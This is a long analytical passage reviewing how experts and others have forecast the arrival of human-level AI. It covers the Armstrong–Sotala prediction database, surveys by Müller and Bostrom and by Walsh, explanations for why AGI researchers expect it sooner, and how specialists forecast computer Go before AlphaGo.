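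Armstrong rightly called the data "incredibly sparse". The pessimism of the "others" is based on eight people. Given the counts above, if AGI researchers and other AI researchers were equally likely to choose 10 to 25 years, chance alone would still put the AGI researchers ahead by at least the observed margin about one time in nine.

Grace's correction in 2016 removed the evidence for the claim that experts forecast like laypeople, but nobody showed that the claim was false. When both kinds of AI researcher are combined, 13 of 35 (37%) chose 10 to 25 years, compared with 8 of 23 (35%) for futurists and others combined. A two-way comparison with the right labels might therefore have looked much like the wrong one, because each group mixes optimists with pessimists. Whether the claim holds also depends heavily on whether Kurzweil and other futurists count as laypeople.

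A difference between groups also doesn't show which group is better informed. AI Impacts suggests that AGI researchers may know something other people don't, or that optimists may be more likely to take up AGI research. Discussion in 2026 has moved towards the earlier dates. An essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) carried in March, puts the current range of opinion from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The median predictions of AGI researchers and futurists fall inside that range, while the median for other AI researchers falls just outside it. But this compares old opinions with newer ones, and both could still turn out to be wrong.

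### Disagreement as evidence

Some readers took Grace's correction to mean that AI researchers might be good forecasters. Sotala replied that it removed only one of several lines of evidence against this. Experts still disagreed widely, many past forecasts had failed, and the psychology of expertise gave little reason to expect skill at a task without feedback.

The disagreement remains without the bad labels. In Armstrong's new table, nearly as many of the AI researchers who weren't working on AGI put AI more than 75 years away as put it 10 to 25 years away. At least one of these groups must be badly wrong, so trusting a single AI researcher's date is very risky.

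Some of the spread has causes other than poor judgment, though. The forecasts date from 1950 to 2012, and someone writing in 1965 didn't have the evidence available in 2010. Armstrong's rules also put childlike, human-level and superhuman machines on the same scale. AI Impacts has argued that the middle of a widely scattered set of forecasts can still be informative if their errors are independent.

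The errors probably weren't independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions in the edited dataset came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists and 18 by a close group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012 and mostly published on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created. People working for MIRI had also assembled the collection. Muehlhauser thought that people in machine learning circles might have found quite different forecasts if they had done the searching. By 2018 there were about 1,300 public predictions, including survey answers, according to an AI Impacts count cited in *Forecasting AI Progress*.

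People who publish dates also differ from colleagues who have opinions but don't publish them. AI Impacts found that surveys of roughly similar groups tended to give later dates than public statements did, with a difference on the order of a decade. About half the surveys were clearly later, and the rest were close to the statements. The same problem affects recent forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* found that forecasts for 2025 made in the preceding two years or so had mostly overestimated progress, and added that people who expect little progress are less likely to publish a forecast.

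Early sceptics also dropped out of the analysis, because a claim that AI is impossible has no date to plot. Armstrong observed that people readily made such claims in the first decades of computing. Later sceptics were more inclined to say "in a century or two", which can be plotted. The early forecasts therefore look more uniformly hopeful than early opinion was.

Muehlhauser gives a more troubling reason to doubt the dates. Hardly any forecasters explained their reasoning in enough detail for someone else to find a specific step to dispute. In conversation he sometimes found such a step, and sometimes changed the other person's mind about it. But he reports that this rarely changed their date, and he suspected that his own date might be just as hard to shift. If the stated reasons don't produce the date, we learn little about whether to believe it by checking them.

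### Always twenty years away

The cluster at 16 to 25 years also survived the correction, because it held more than a third of all 95 predictions, regardless of who made them. Armstrong and Sotala took it as weak evidence that experts favour predicting AI that far ahead. But the cluster may instead reflect how many recent forecasters chose dates around 2030. The median predicted date in the database was 2030, and most of the predictions were recent. Anyone who named 2030 between 2005 and 2012 was predicting a wait of 18 to 25 years, whether or not they favoured that interval. A reader who commented on Armstrong's post redrew the chart to show which forecasts shared an arrival date, and saw several groups, including one of early forecasts of robots by 2000.

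The claim that forecasters always put AI twenty years away requires old forecasts to resemble new ones. Armstrong thought the failed forecasts did. He wrote that well-informed modern experts would be extraordinarily unlikely to reach the same distribution of predictions as their mistaken predecessors.

AI Impacts found a flaw in this argument that is separate from the spreadsheet error. Failed forecasts aren't a representative sample of old forecasts, because those with short timelines fail first. Suppose that every ten years, equal numbers of people predict AI in ten, twenty and thirty years, and that AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2010.

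| Made in | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | failed | failed | failed |
| 1990 | failed | failed | open |
| 2000 | failed | open | open |
| 2010 | open | open | open |

Forecasting habits never change in this example, yet ten-year forecasts make up half of the failed forecasts and only a third of all forecasts. For the failed forecasts to have the same mix of waits as the whole collection, recent forecasters would have had to choose shorter waits than earlier ones. If anything, Armstrong and Sotala's evidence pointed in the opposite direction from their conclusion.

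The conclusion may still be partly right. AI Impacts compared forecasts from before and after 2000 and found similar predicted waits. The largest difference between the two distributions was about 15 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The six forecasts from before 1980 were more optimistic. Most of the others were made within a couple of decades of one another, so the comparison covers too short a period to show that the predicted wait has stayed constant throughout AI's history.

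A constant wait wouldn't prove bias either. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year. Their median wait is about 23 years, because 0.97 to the power 23 is roughly one half. If AI is still missing ten years later and nothing has changed their mind, they will say 23 years again. They are coherently reporting that they don't know, not protecting a reputation or hoping to escape death. But they have also learned nothing about the date from ten years of research. Muehlhauser similarly suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems unrealistic and anything later seems overconfident.

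Platt's law is the joke that AI is always thirty years away. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes a test by Matthew Barnett, who fitted a trend line to the AI Impacts data. The fit was poor until he removed every date after 2100, which he admitted was arbitrary. The law then looked passable, with a median wait of 25 years. Alexander judged that the average forecast had moved later by about a year per year from 1960 to the time of writing, but not obviously since 1980.

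In more recent surveys, the predicted wait has not stayed constant. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* reports that AI Impacts' surveys of researchers gave median dates for HLMI of 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The wait fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24. Researchers were plainly responding to something, most likely the systems that had just appeared. The 2023 wait is within the old window of 16 to 25 years, but only because researchers moved the predicted date earlier. A habit of always predicting the same wait would have moved it later.

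### Steady work and new ideas

The spreadsheet error didn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's argument about why the arrival of AI should be hard to date. It rests on their distinction between grind, or steady work, and insight. Managers can predict how long grind will take as long as they aren't directly involved in the project. Even video games, which take a lot of creative work, usually aren't absurdly late. The extreme case is Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, where the efforts of thousands of engineers average out into a smooth curve.

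Armstrong and Sotala's example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2012. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In 2012, the conjecture's age suggested that a proof wasn't close, but forecasters had little else to go on. Forecasters of AI were worse off in one respect, because mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove, while nobody could list the ideas that AI still lacked. The outlook would improve if any one of several ideas would be enough, but they wanted good grounds for assuming that.

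Armstrong and Sotala did not conclude that forecasts based on grind are better. Such a forecast is only as good as its argument that AI needs no new ideas, and forecasts that AI will arrive when computers match the brain often lack that argument. They thought plans to scan and simulate a human brain were among the few with a convincing argument that grind alone would be enough.

Moravec's forecast shows how much this omission can matter. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI by 2010, from the growth of computing power and an estimate of how much the brain uses. He predicted the grind almost perfectly. Astral Codex Ten recounts that in 2008, two years early, computers reached the power he had projected. Yet human-level AI did not arrive in 2010.

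Insight and grind may be less separate than this suggests. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Alexander quotes, argues that computing power also drives much of the progress in ideas, because it lets researchers run more experiments and find methods that only work at scale. If so, insight follows hardware and is roughly predictable. Paul Christiano, another researcher, looked for evidence in computer chess. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about 50 times less computing than the actual winner. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than 1,000 times, which makes grind look much more important. But the result depends on the standard of play. Ideas mattered more for reaching the level of 2015, which nobody could have done just by running the old algorithms on more hardware.

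In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a forecast like Moravec's but much more careful, which also estimated the computing needed to train a system and allowed for better algorithms. Its median was 2052. In his 2026 essay, Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing the current boom and the gains from larger models, but says that a timeline centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Moravec's date was too early and Cotra's now looks too late. Both had a measured trend in computing to extend, but they could not learn from it how much computing AGI would take.

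## Polls that asked different groups: Müller and Bostrom, and Walsh

The prediction database held only dates that people had chosen to publish. Polls avoid that problem, but pollsters have to choose whom to invite. In polls with similar questions between 2009 and 2017, the median forecast was about 2040 among AGI researchers and among readers of a news website, while the medians for other AI researchers and roboticists ranged from 2050 to 2065.

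### The 2009 conference poll

In March 2009 the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at a Washington conference on artificial general intelligence. Most expected human-level AI within the coming decades, according to *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011). AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. To pass, a machine has to converse well enough for people to take it for human. The pollsters suggested an hour's conversation to respondents who asked which version of the test to consider, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks.

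With 21 respondents, replacing two or three could have moved the median by years. Seventeen respondents did AI research, but six were PhD students and one was a patent attorney. They also disagreed about the order in which AI would reach the milestones. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to hide its superior abilities.

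Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, argued that these specialists' predictions deserved careful consideration because they had so much relevant expertise. The paper's claim that its results broadly agreed with a 2006 poll at AI@50, a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, is hard to accept. Only 23 of the 123 people who answered at AI@50 (19%) expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within fifty years, and 50 said "never". Some of the difference may be due to the wording, which was more demanding than a Turing test, and some to the audience, since few people at AI@50 worked on AGI. When Goertzel and the writer James Barrat polled another AGI conference in 2011, nearly half of the 60 respondents expected AGI before 2030, as Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey*.

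### Four groups and one median

Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, wanted a larger and broader sample. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they approached four groups:

- They invited the 88 participants of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised. Most of these people did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily.
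- They invited 111 people from two AGI conferences held together in Oxford in December 2012, about ten days after announcing the poll there. Most of this group did technical work.
- They wrote to the mailing list of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers and had about 250 members.
- They took the 100 most cited living authors in AI from Microsoft's academic search engine and looked for their email addresses on the web.

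Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI (here, a machine as good as a typical human at most professions) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming no major disruption to science. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Share of all replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 25% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
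| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 42% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 15% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 17% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| **All** | **170 of 549** | **31%** | | **2022** | **2040** | **2075** |

The combined 50% year was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, though the other groups each gave 2048 or 2050. AGI conference-goers made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the replies, because they had the highest response rate. The Greek association made up 46% of the people invited but only 15% of the replies. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the philosophy and AGI conferences, which together supplied 115 of the 170 replies.

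Including the AGI group made the combined 50% year eight to ten years earlier. The median of a pooled set of answers can't fall outside the range of the groups' own medians, so without the AGI group the combined 50% year would have been somewhere from 2048 to 2050. The group made less difference to the 10% year, which would have been between 2020 and 2024 without it. Müller and Bostrom published the results by group and summarised the 50% estimate as "around 2040-2050".

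AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) mistakenly lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 as the answers of the most cited authors. Those are the poll's combined figures, so readers who relied on this list could think the field's leading authors agreed with AGI researchers on an even chance by 2040.

The correct figures aren't so far apart either. The most cited authors gave a 50% year ten years later than the AGI group's and a 90% year only five years later. The two groups' mean 50% years were almost identical, at 2072 and 2073, although a few very distant answers can dominate a mean. The groups differed more about what would follow HLMI. The median AGI respondent gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of it, while the median most-cited author gave 50%.

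### The people who didn't answer

Many sceptics thought HLMI unlikely or even a confused idea, so they had a reason to ignore the questionnaire. Dreyfus refused to respond to what he called "such a biased questionnaire" and thought that talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's failures. Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether people like him had skewed the results by not responding. They randomly picked 28 people who hadn't replied, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 of the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond.

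Of the 28 non-respondents contacted again, three replied. The two from the most-cited group gave dates for an even chance of HLMI that averaged about 2025, a quarter of a century before their group's median. The conference participant gave a date later than the conference group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but anyone as hostile as Dreyfus would have been among the 25 who still hadn't replied.

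Some sceptics did take part. Seven respondents said HLMI would never have a 50% chance of existing, and 28 said it would never have a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom reported these answers but left them out of the medians. This hardly affects the median for the 50% year. The median for the 90% year, 2075, comes from the roughly 142 people who named a date. If the other 28 answers were counted as later than any date, the median would be the year by which about 60% of the 142 dates fall, which is probably later than 2075.

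Respondents' comments, published in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, include complaints about both the sample and the question. The cognitive scientist Mark Bishop suspected "an over-optimistic bias" unless the respondents included plenty of engineers who worked in AI. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer didn't know what "most human professions" meant, since new professions keep appearing. An anonymous respondent noticed that the threshold depends on how finely one divides professions. If "scientist" is one profession, a machine needs fewer successes to reach "most" than if every branch of science counts separately. Another respondent found it harder to give dates after reading Armstrong's recent work.

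### Walsh's specialists and readers

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, suspected that the AGI researchers in the 2012–13 poll had made its forecasts too optimistic. Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, had criticized the poll on similar grounds in 2016. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) used the same definition of HLMI to survey both people outside the field and specialists who mostly didn't work on AGI.

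Walsh surveyed authors from two leading AI conferences (the 2015 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and a 2011 international conference) and got 200 replies. For robotics, he wrote to authors from a 2016 conference and fellows of a professional society until he had at least 100 replies, ending with 101. The 548 non-specialists clicked a link in an article on *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public. The survey ran from 20 January to 5 February 2017.

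| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics specialists | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Article readers | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

These dates look more exact than they are. Walsh offered a list of options (2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100, and never) and calculated the medians by interpolating between them. Nobody could answer 2061, and someone who thought 2060 most likely had to choose between 2050 and 2075. No option named a year beyond 2100, and Walsh doesn't explain how he placed later answers, so we can conclude little from 2109 and 2118 except that the typical specialist wasn't 90% confident of HLMI by 2100.

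The gap of more than twenty years between specialists and readers is too large for the options alone to explain. Walsh concluded that society may have more time to prepare for automation than the public fears, and that public expectations about AI might need dampening. Those conclusions follow only if the specialists were right, which the survey can't show because it measured how far two groups disagreed about an event that hadn't happened.

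The readers were also not typical of the public. They were well educated (85% had a degree), more than a third were 34 or younger, and all had chosen to read about AI. The article described Libratus, a program that had just beaten top poker players, and then a 2013 study by Frey and Osborne on how many jobs machines might take. Before asking about HLMI, the survey asked which of 70 occupations were at risk in the next two decades. The median answer was 37 among readers, 33 among AI authors and 29 among roboticists. Frey and Osborne had also labelled 37 of them at risk. The match may be a coincidence, but reading about a machine's victory and a forecast of lost jobs just before the survey influenced the readers' answers.

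Zhang (2019) reported a similar result from a survey of the American public, though. Respondents put the chance of HLMI within ten years at 54%, an earlier forecast than even Walsh's readers gave. In the regrouped prediction database, by contrast, people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists gave the latest dates. Outsiders can therefore seem more or less optimistic than AI researchers, depending on which outsiders are sampled.

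Specialists' forecasts also varied between surveys. Walsh's AI authors gave a 50% year eleven years later than the most cited authors had in 2013, using the same definition, although Walsh had thought that advances in deep learning might bring forecasts forward. Conference authors may be more cautious than famous senior researchers, or going through 70 occupations may have reminded respondents how much a machine would have to do. The different answer format could also explain some of the gap. Grace and colleagues were reassured by Walsh's survey, because their own machine learning authors gave 2057 by one calculation, close to his 2061 and 2065. But their definition of HLMI was much stricter than Walsh's, so the answers should not have been so close if both groups had read their definitions carefully.

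By December 2026, machines could do much professional work but could not carry out most human professions, many of which are physical. This is only weak evidence against the earlier forecasts. Someone who gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022 receives a Brier penalty of only 0.01 if it does not arrive by then. By 2023 AI researchers' median had moved more than halfway towards the readers' date, so Walsh's confidence that the public needed correcting now looks premature, though the readers may have had poor reasons for expecting HLMI early.

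### Why AGI researchers expect AGI sooner

In Müller and Bostrom's poll, AGI researchers' 50% year was ten years earlier than the most cited authors'. In the recent half of AI Impacts' regrouped database, their median was eighteen years earlier than other AI researchers'. Grace gave three possible reasons in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (2015). People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. AGI researchers may know something that other AI researchers haven't yet learned. Or they may underestimate how long their own project will take (the planning fallacy).

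The selection explanation does not require anyone to reason badly. Suppose 100 AI researchers have the same information but differ in temperament, and their dates for AGI are spread evenly from 2030 to 2090, with a median of 2060. If the 20 with the earliest dates go into AGI research, their median is 2036 and the median of the other 80 is 2066. The two medians differ by 30 years even though both groups have the same information. The AGI group's median is 24 years earlier than the whole field's, while the other group's is only six years later. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes the same point in general terms and concludes that most of any such bias should be in the smaller, selected group.

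Selection very likely played some part. Sam Freed, who answered Müller and Bostrom's poll, wrote that he would be working on something other than human-like AI if he were not strongly optimistic about the years ahead. Grace found it hard to imagine that selection explained none of the gap.

Only the knowledge explanation would justify giving AGI researchers extra weight. They spend their time on the problem, while most AI researchers work on narrower ones such as reading mammograms. But if they understood better than others how close AGI was, they might also have understood better how it would come about, and the polls give little sign that they did. In 2009 most AGI conference respondents favoured combining many methods, and no specific approach had strong support. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came top with 48%,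 ahead of the three that turned out to be the main ingredients of later progress: artificial neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%).

The AGI group did no better on this question than the others. Its answers differed significantly from theirs only on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it. 46% of AGI respondents chose it, and none of the most cited authors did. Emulation has had little to do with AI's progress since. This weakens the idea that AGI researchers gave earlier dates because they understood better how AI would develop, though someone can be wrong about how a technology will arrive and still be right about when.

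The respondents in 2009 were no better at foreseeing the importance of money. Most thought that an extra $100 billion a year would bring AGI forward by only a few years, partly because they believed AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. (Some questionnaires gave the figure as $1 billion because of a typo.) Goertzel and colleagues argued that these doubts were probably sincere, since the respondents stood to gain most from such funding. That is a fair argument that self-interest didn't bias the answers, but it isn't evidence against selection or the planning fallacy, which both affect sincere people.

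The planning fallacy would shorten everyone's estimated wait for AGI by some proportion, for example by leading AGI researchers to halve theirs. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) found a pattern that looks like this in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. In the summer of 2018, they surveyed people at two large AI conferences in Stockholm and at a conference on human-level AI in Prague, which included that year's AGI conference. They got 119 complete responses from Stockholm and 45 from Prague, then compared the logarithms of the estimated waits, controlling for job, region and gender.

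Attendees of the Prague conference expected a shorter wait than the other group for a single system that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid for. The logarithm of their wait was lower by 0.774, which makes the wait about 46% as long if the logarithms are natural. Their waits for the other demanding scenarios were also about half as long. For AI systems that could together do half of human tasks, their wait was about two thirds as long, a difference that could be due to chance. So the two groups disagreed most about the more general kinds of AI.

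Gruetzemacher and colleagues also reported that the Prague group was less uncertain, but their figures suggest that the group may simply have expected a shorter wait. For the most demanding scenario, the range between the 10% and 90% years was about 47% as wide, nearly the same ratio as for the wait. Halving every forecast wait also halves the range between the dates, even if the forecasters are no more certain.

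The halving doesn't prove that the planning fallacy caused it, because selection can produce it too. Grace ran into the same problem when comparing the shapes of the two groups' forecasts in the prediction database. Selection should make AGI researchers' dates look like the earlier part of other researchers' dates, which they did, and knowledge might make them cluster more narrowly. With so little data, selection, knowledge and the planning fallacy all predicted much the same graph.

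Other AI researchers may also be biased. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of 2014 discussion notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, cites Nils Nilsson's observation that AI researchers remember past embarrassments and try hard to stay respectable. If they give later dates for that reason, some of the gap between their forecasts and the AGI researchers' is their own error.

The readers Walsh polled and the Americans Zhang surveyed were more optimistic than AI researchers, which complicates these explanations. AI Impacts had expected the public to be more pessimistic than AI researchers, because optimism would draw people into AI in general as well as into AGI. Grace likewise expected AI researchers' dates to fall between those of AGI researchers and the public if knowledge explained the gap. Working on AI may teach people about obstacles that newspaper stories leave out, or it may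 make them too attentive to obstacles. Either way, optimism can't simply rise with closeness to the work.

### Why volunteered dates run early

AI Impacts found that public statements give earlier dates for AI than surveys do. The main reason is that people who expect AI in ten years have cause for alarm or excitement, so they are more likely to write about it than people who expect it in a hundred.

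AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a hypothetical case in which the bias arises even though nobody is trying to attract attention. Ten authors write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the others have no reason to. The median date given in the books would fall in the 2020s, though the median for all ten authors is about 2050.

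Collectors can make this worse by recording only one side of a disagreement. The original database included Kurzweil's bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 but not Mitchell Kapor's bet against him. It also counted several people as predicting AI in 70 years, but they had apparently been offered "within 70 years" as an answer, so the figure came mostly from the question. Those in the same group who chose "much later" or "never" were left out. AI Impacts tried to remove such entries from its edited version.

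Surveys reduce these problems because answering is quick, usually anonymous and doesn't require a striking opinion. AI Impacts adds that people mostly decide whether to take part before they see the questions. But Müller and Bostrom's invitation to the most cited authors named the subject and said the results would appear in a book called *Superintelligence*, so people could decide whether to answer based on their views on the subject. Grace and colleagues left the subject out of their invitations to avoid this.

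Asking the wrong people can also skew a survey's results. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those targeted AGI researchers, who work in a small specialty within AI. The typical date forecast in these surveys could therefore be too early even if everyone invited had answered.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The arrival of AGI will not settle why the groups disagreed. If it comes in the 2030s, AGI researchers' forecasts will have been closer than most, but so would those of optimists who had no special knowledge and were lucky that progress was fast.

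Following the same people over time would be more useful. If AGI researchers already expected AGI soon as students, before they chose a specialty, that would support the idea that people with early dates choose to work on AGI. If their dates moved earlier after they joined AGI projects, they had either learned something or begun to underestimate how long their own work would take. Pollsters have rarely followed individuals. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when researchers who had answered the 2016 survey answered again in 2019, their combined 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076. These were machine learning authors in general, though, so the change can't explain why AGI researchers differ.

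A pollster could test whether AGI researchers' early dates reflect knowledge or the planning fallacy by asking them about projects other than their own. People are usually more realistic about other people's deadlines, so if the planning fallacy explains the early dates, AGI researchers should expect rival approaches to take much longer. If they know something other AI researchers don't, they should also be able to explain it and change those researchers' forecasts. In Muehlhauser's experience, though, argument rarely changes anyone's date, which makes this second test less promising.

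Asking about the past is another way to reduce wishful thinking. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI specialists how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. AI Impacts reports that around half said 5 to 10%, and almost all the rest said less than 10%. At that pace, reaching human level would take 200 years or more, far longer than specialists say when asked for a date. If AGI researchers gave similar answers about the past but much earlier dates for the future, those dates would more likely reflect optimism than knowledge. Hanson's method is also flawed, because it assumes that progress won't speed up. In language and mathematics, at least, 200 years has turned out to be far too long.

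The most direct test is to score both groups on the same near-term forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked four such questions in 2018, including whether fully self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2021 and, for the Stockholm group, whether OpenAI's program would beat a professional team at the video game *Dota 2*. They couldn't score all the answers when they published, but they checked who had given a probability of 0% or 100%, which they considered a mistake for anyone without inside information. Forty-one of 157 respondents had done so at least once, but allowing for this barely changed the gap between the conferences. The deadlines have now passed, so anyone with the individual answers could compare the groups' Brier scores on the three questions that both answered. Three questions are too few to show which group forecasts better, but a few dozen might be enough.

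## Computer Go and the claim that researchers do not see progress coming

We know when computers beat the best human players at the board game Go, so we can check what specialists had forecast. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explain in *Go-bot, Go* that a player may have more than 250 possible moves, compared with about 40 in chess, and that it is very hard to write a formula for who is ahead. After the computer Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, Go became the usual example of a game computers couldn't master. AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, mastered it in 2016. People at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had expected this to take at least another ten years.

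### Forecasts from before AlphaGo

The most pessimistic well-known forecast came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go fan rather than an AI researcher. Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* reports that he said in 1997 that a computer victory might take a hundred years or longer. In August of that year, Hal Finney (1997) told a mailing list that players of an online betting game put the chance of a computer Go champion before 2020 at about 60%.

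Also in 1997, the programmer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1-dan, a strong amateur rank. John Tromp, a researcher who played at about that level, thought their guesses were too optimistic. He bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, a 2012 blog post, reports that he won 4–0 in 2010 but lost a rematch 3–1 in January 2012 to the program Zen. He may have been lucky to win in 2010. According to computer-go.info, Zen's online rating was already high enough that it ought to have beaten him, but its author kept it out of the match.

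Zen used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had transformed computer Go since 2006. The program plays out thousands of partly random games from the current position and prefers the moves that most often lead to a win. Zen rose from 1-dan on a popular Go server in 2009 to 5-dan in 2012. In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that progress had been slower over the past few years. They believed programs would "eventually" match human grandmasters, but gave no date.

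In 2014, *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom how long it would take a machine to win at Go without a handicap. Coulom had written Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs, and had coined the name Monte Carlo tree search. He said maybe ten years, and added that he didn't like making predictions. Miles Brundage pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), less than two weeks before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, that others had expected it sooner.

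| Year | Forecaster | Computers beat the best players | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist | Perhaps 2097 or later | About 80 years too late |
| 1997 | Players of a betting game | 60% chance before 2020 | It happened |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, a designer of Deep Blue | Possible within ten years | About right |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2015 | One year too early |
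| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | Maybe 2024 | Eight years too late |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, games researcher | 2020 at the latest | It happened |

Hsu was right about the date but not the method. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* describes his plan to search huge numbers of positions on a special-purpose machine, as Deep Blue had done. AlphaGo instead used neural networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, to suggest moves and judge positions. In December 2014, researchers published early results suggesting that such networks might work. In a headline that month, listed on the Chessprogramming wiki, *Technology Review* predicted that the networks would beat the best human players.

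In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none, though Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result the following January in *AlphaGo*. The program next played Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had been among the world's best players for a decade. Lee said he was confident he could win "at least this time", according to *Game over?*, a 2016 news report. He lost in March by four games to one.

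### Whether the specialists failed

Coulom's estimate was a fair reading of recent progress. In 2014 Crazy Stone still needed a four-stone head start, worth roughly four amateur ranks, to beat a top professional. Zen had gained four ranks in the three years to 2012, and at that pace programs would have closed the gap in 2017. But between 2012 and January 2016 the best program's rank rose only from 5-dan to 7-dan, and at that pace they would have needed until 2022. This arithmetic is rough because ranks are not evenly spaced, but it explains why Yamashita, who extended the trend while it was steep, disagreed with Coulom, who guessed after it had flattened. Both knew the game and its programs well, but neither could tell from the trend which pace would last.

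DeepMind then put far more computing power and people into Go than anyone had before. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors against Fan, while programs at a November 2014 event ran on two-core laptops. Brundage counted 15 to 20 people on the AlphaGo team, compared with one or two on a rival program at Facebook. In DeepMind's own tests, extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. On its smallest configuration, AlphaGo may have been no stronger than the latest version of Zen.

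That excuses part of Coulom's error. He was forecasting the progress of hobbyists and small university groups, and had not been told that a large company was about to join in. But Google had bought DeepMind months before the *Wired* article, and specialists in game AI agreed at a meeting around the start of 2015 that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress. Better methods mattered too. In October 2017 DeepMind published a version that ran on a single machine with four specialised chips and won all 100 games against the program that had defeated Lee. Training it still took resources few Go programmers had, but Coulom's date would have been too late even for a program that played on modest hardware.

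Missing by eight years is also a smaller error than it sounds. Suppose Coulom meant that a win had an even chance of coming within ten years, with the same chance each year until it happened. He would then have given it about a 13% chance of coming within two years. Events with a 13% chance happen often enough that one of them is little evidence of a forecaster's skill.

Nobody had polled Go researchers systematically, so the claim that "experts" expected to wait another decade rests mostly on a few quotations, which Brundage called "cherry-picked and unscientific". The same objection applies to the forecasts he cited against it, since people collected them after the result and are more likely to remember good guesses. The safest conclusion is that specialists' forecasts differed by about a decade and that the actual date fell within their range.

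### Yudkowsky's argument from silence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a much broader claim in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The title refers to an experiment in which students sat in a room filling with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but most did nothing when the people around them ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works by making it socially acceptable to leave, and he expects no equivalent for AGI. Anyone who plans to start preparing once experts agree that AGI is close may therefore wait until it is too late.

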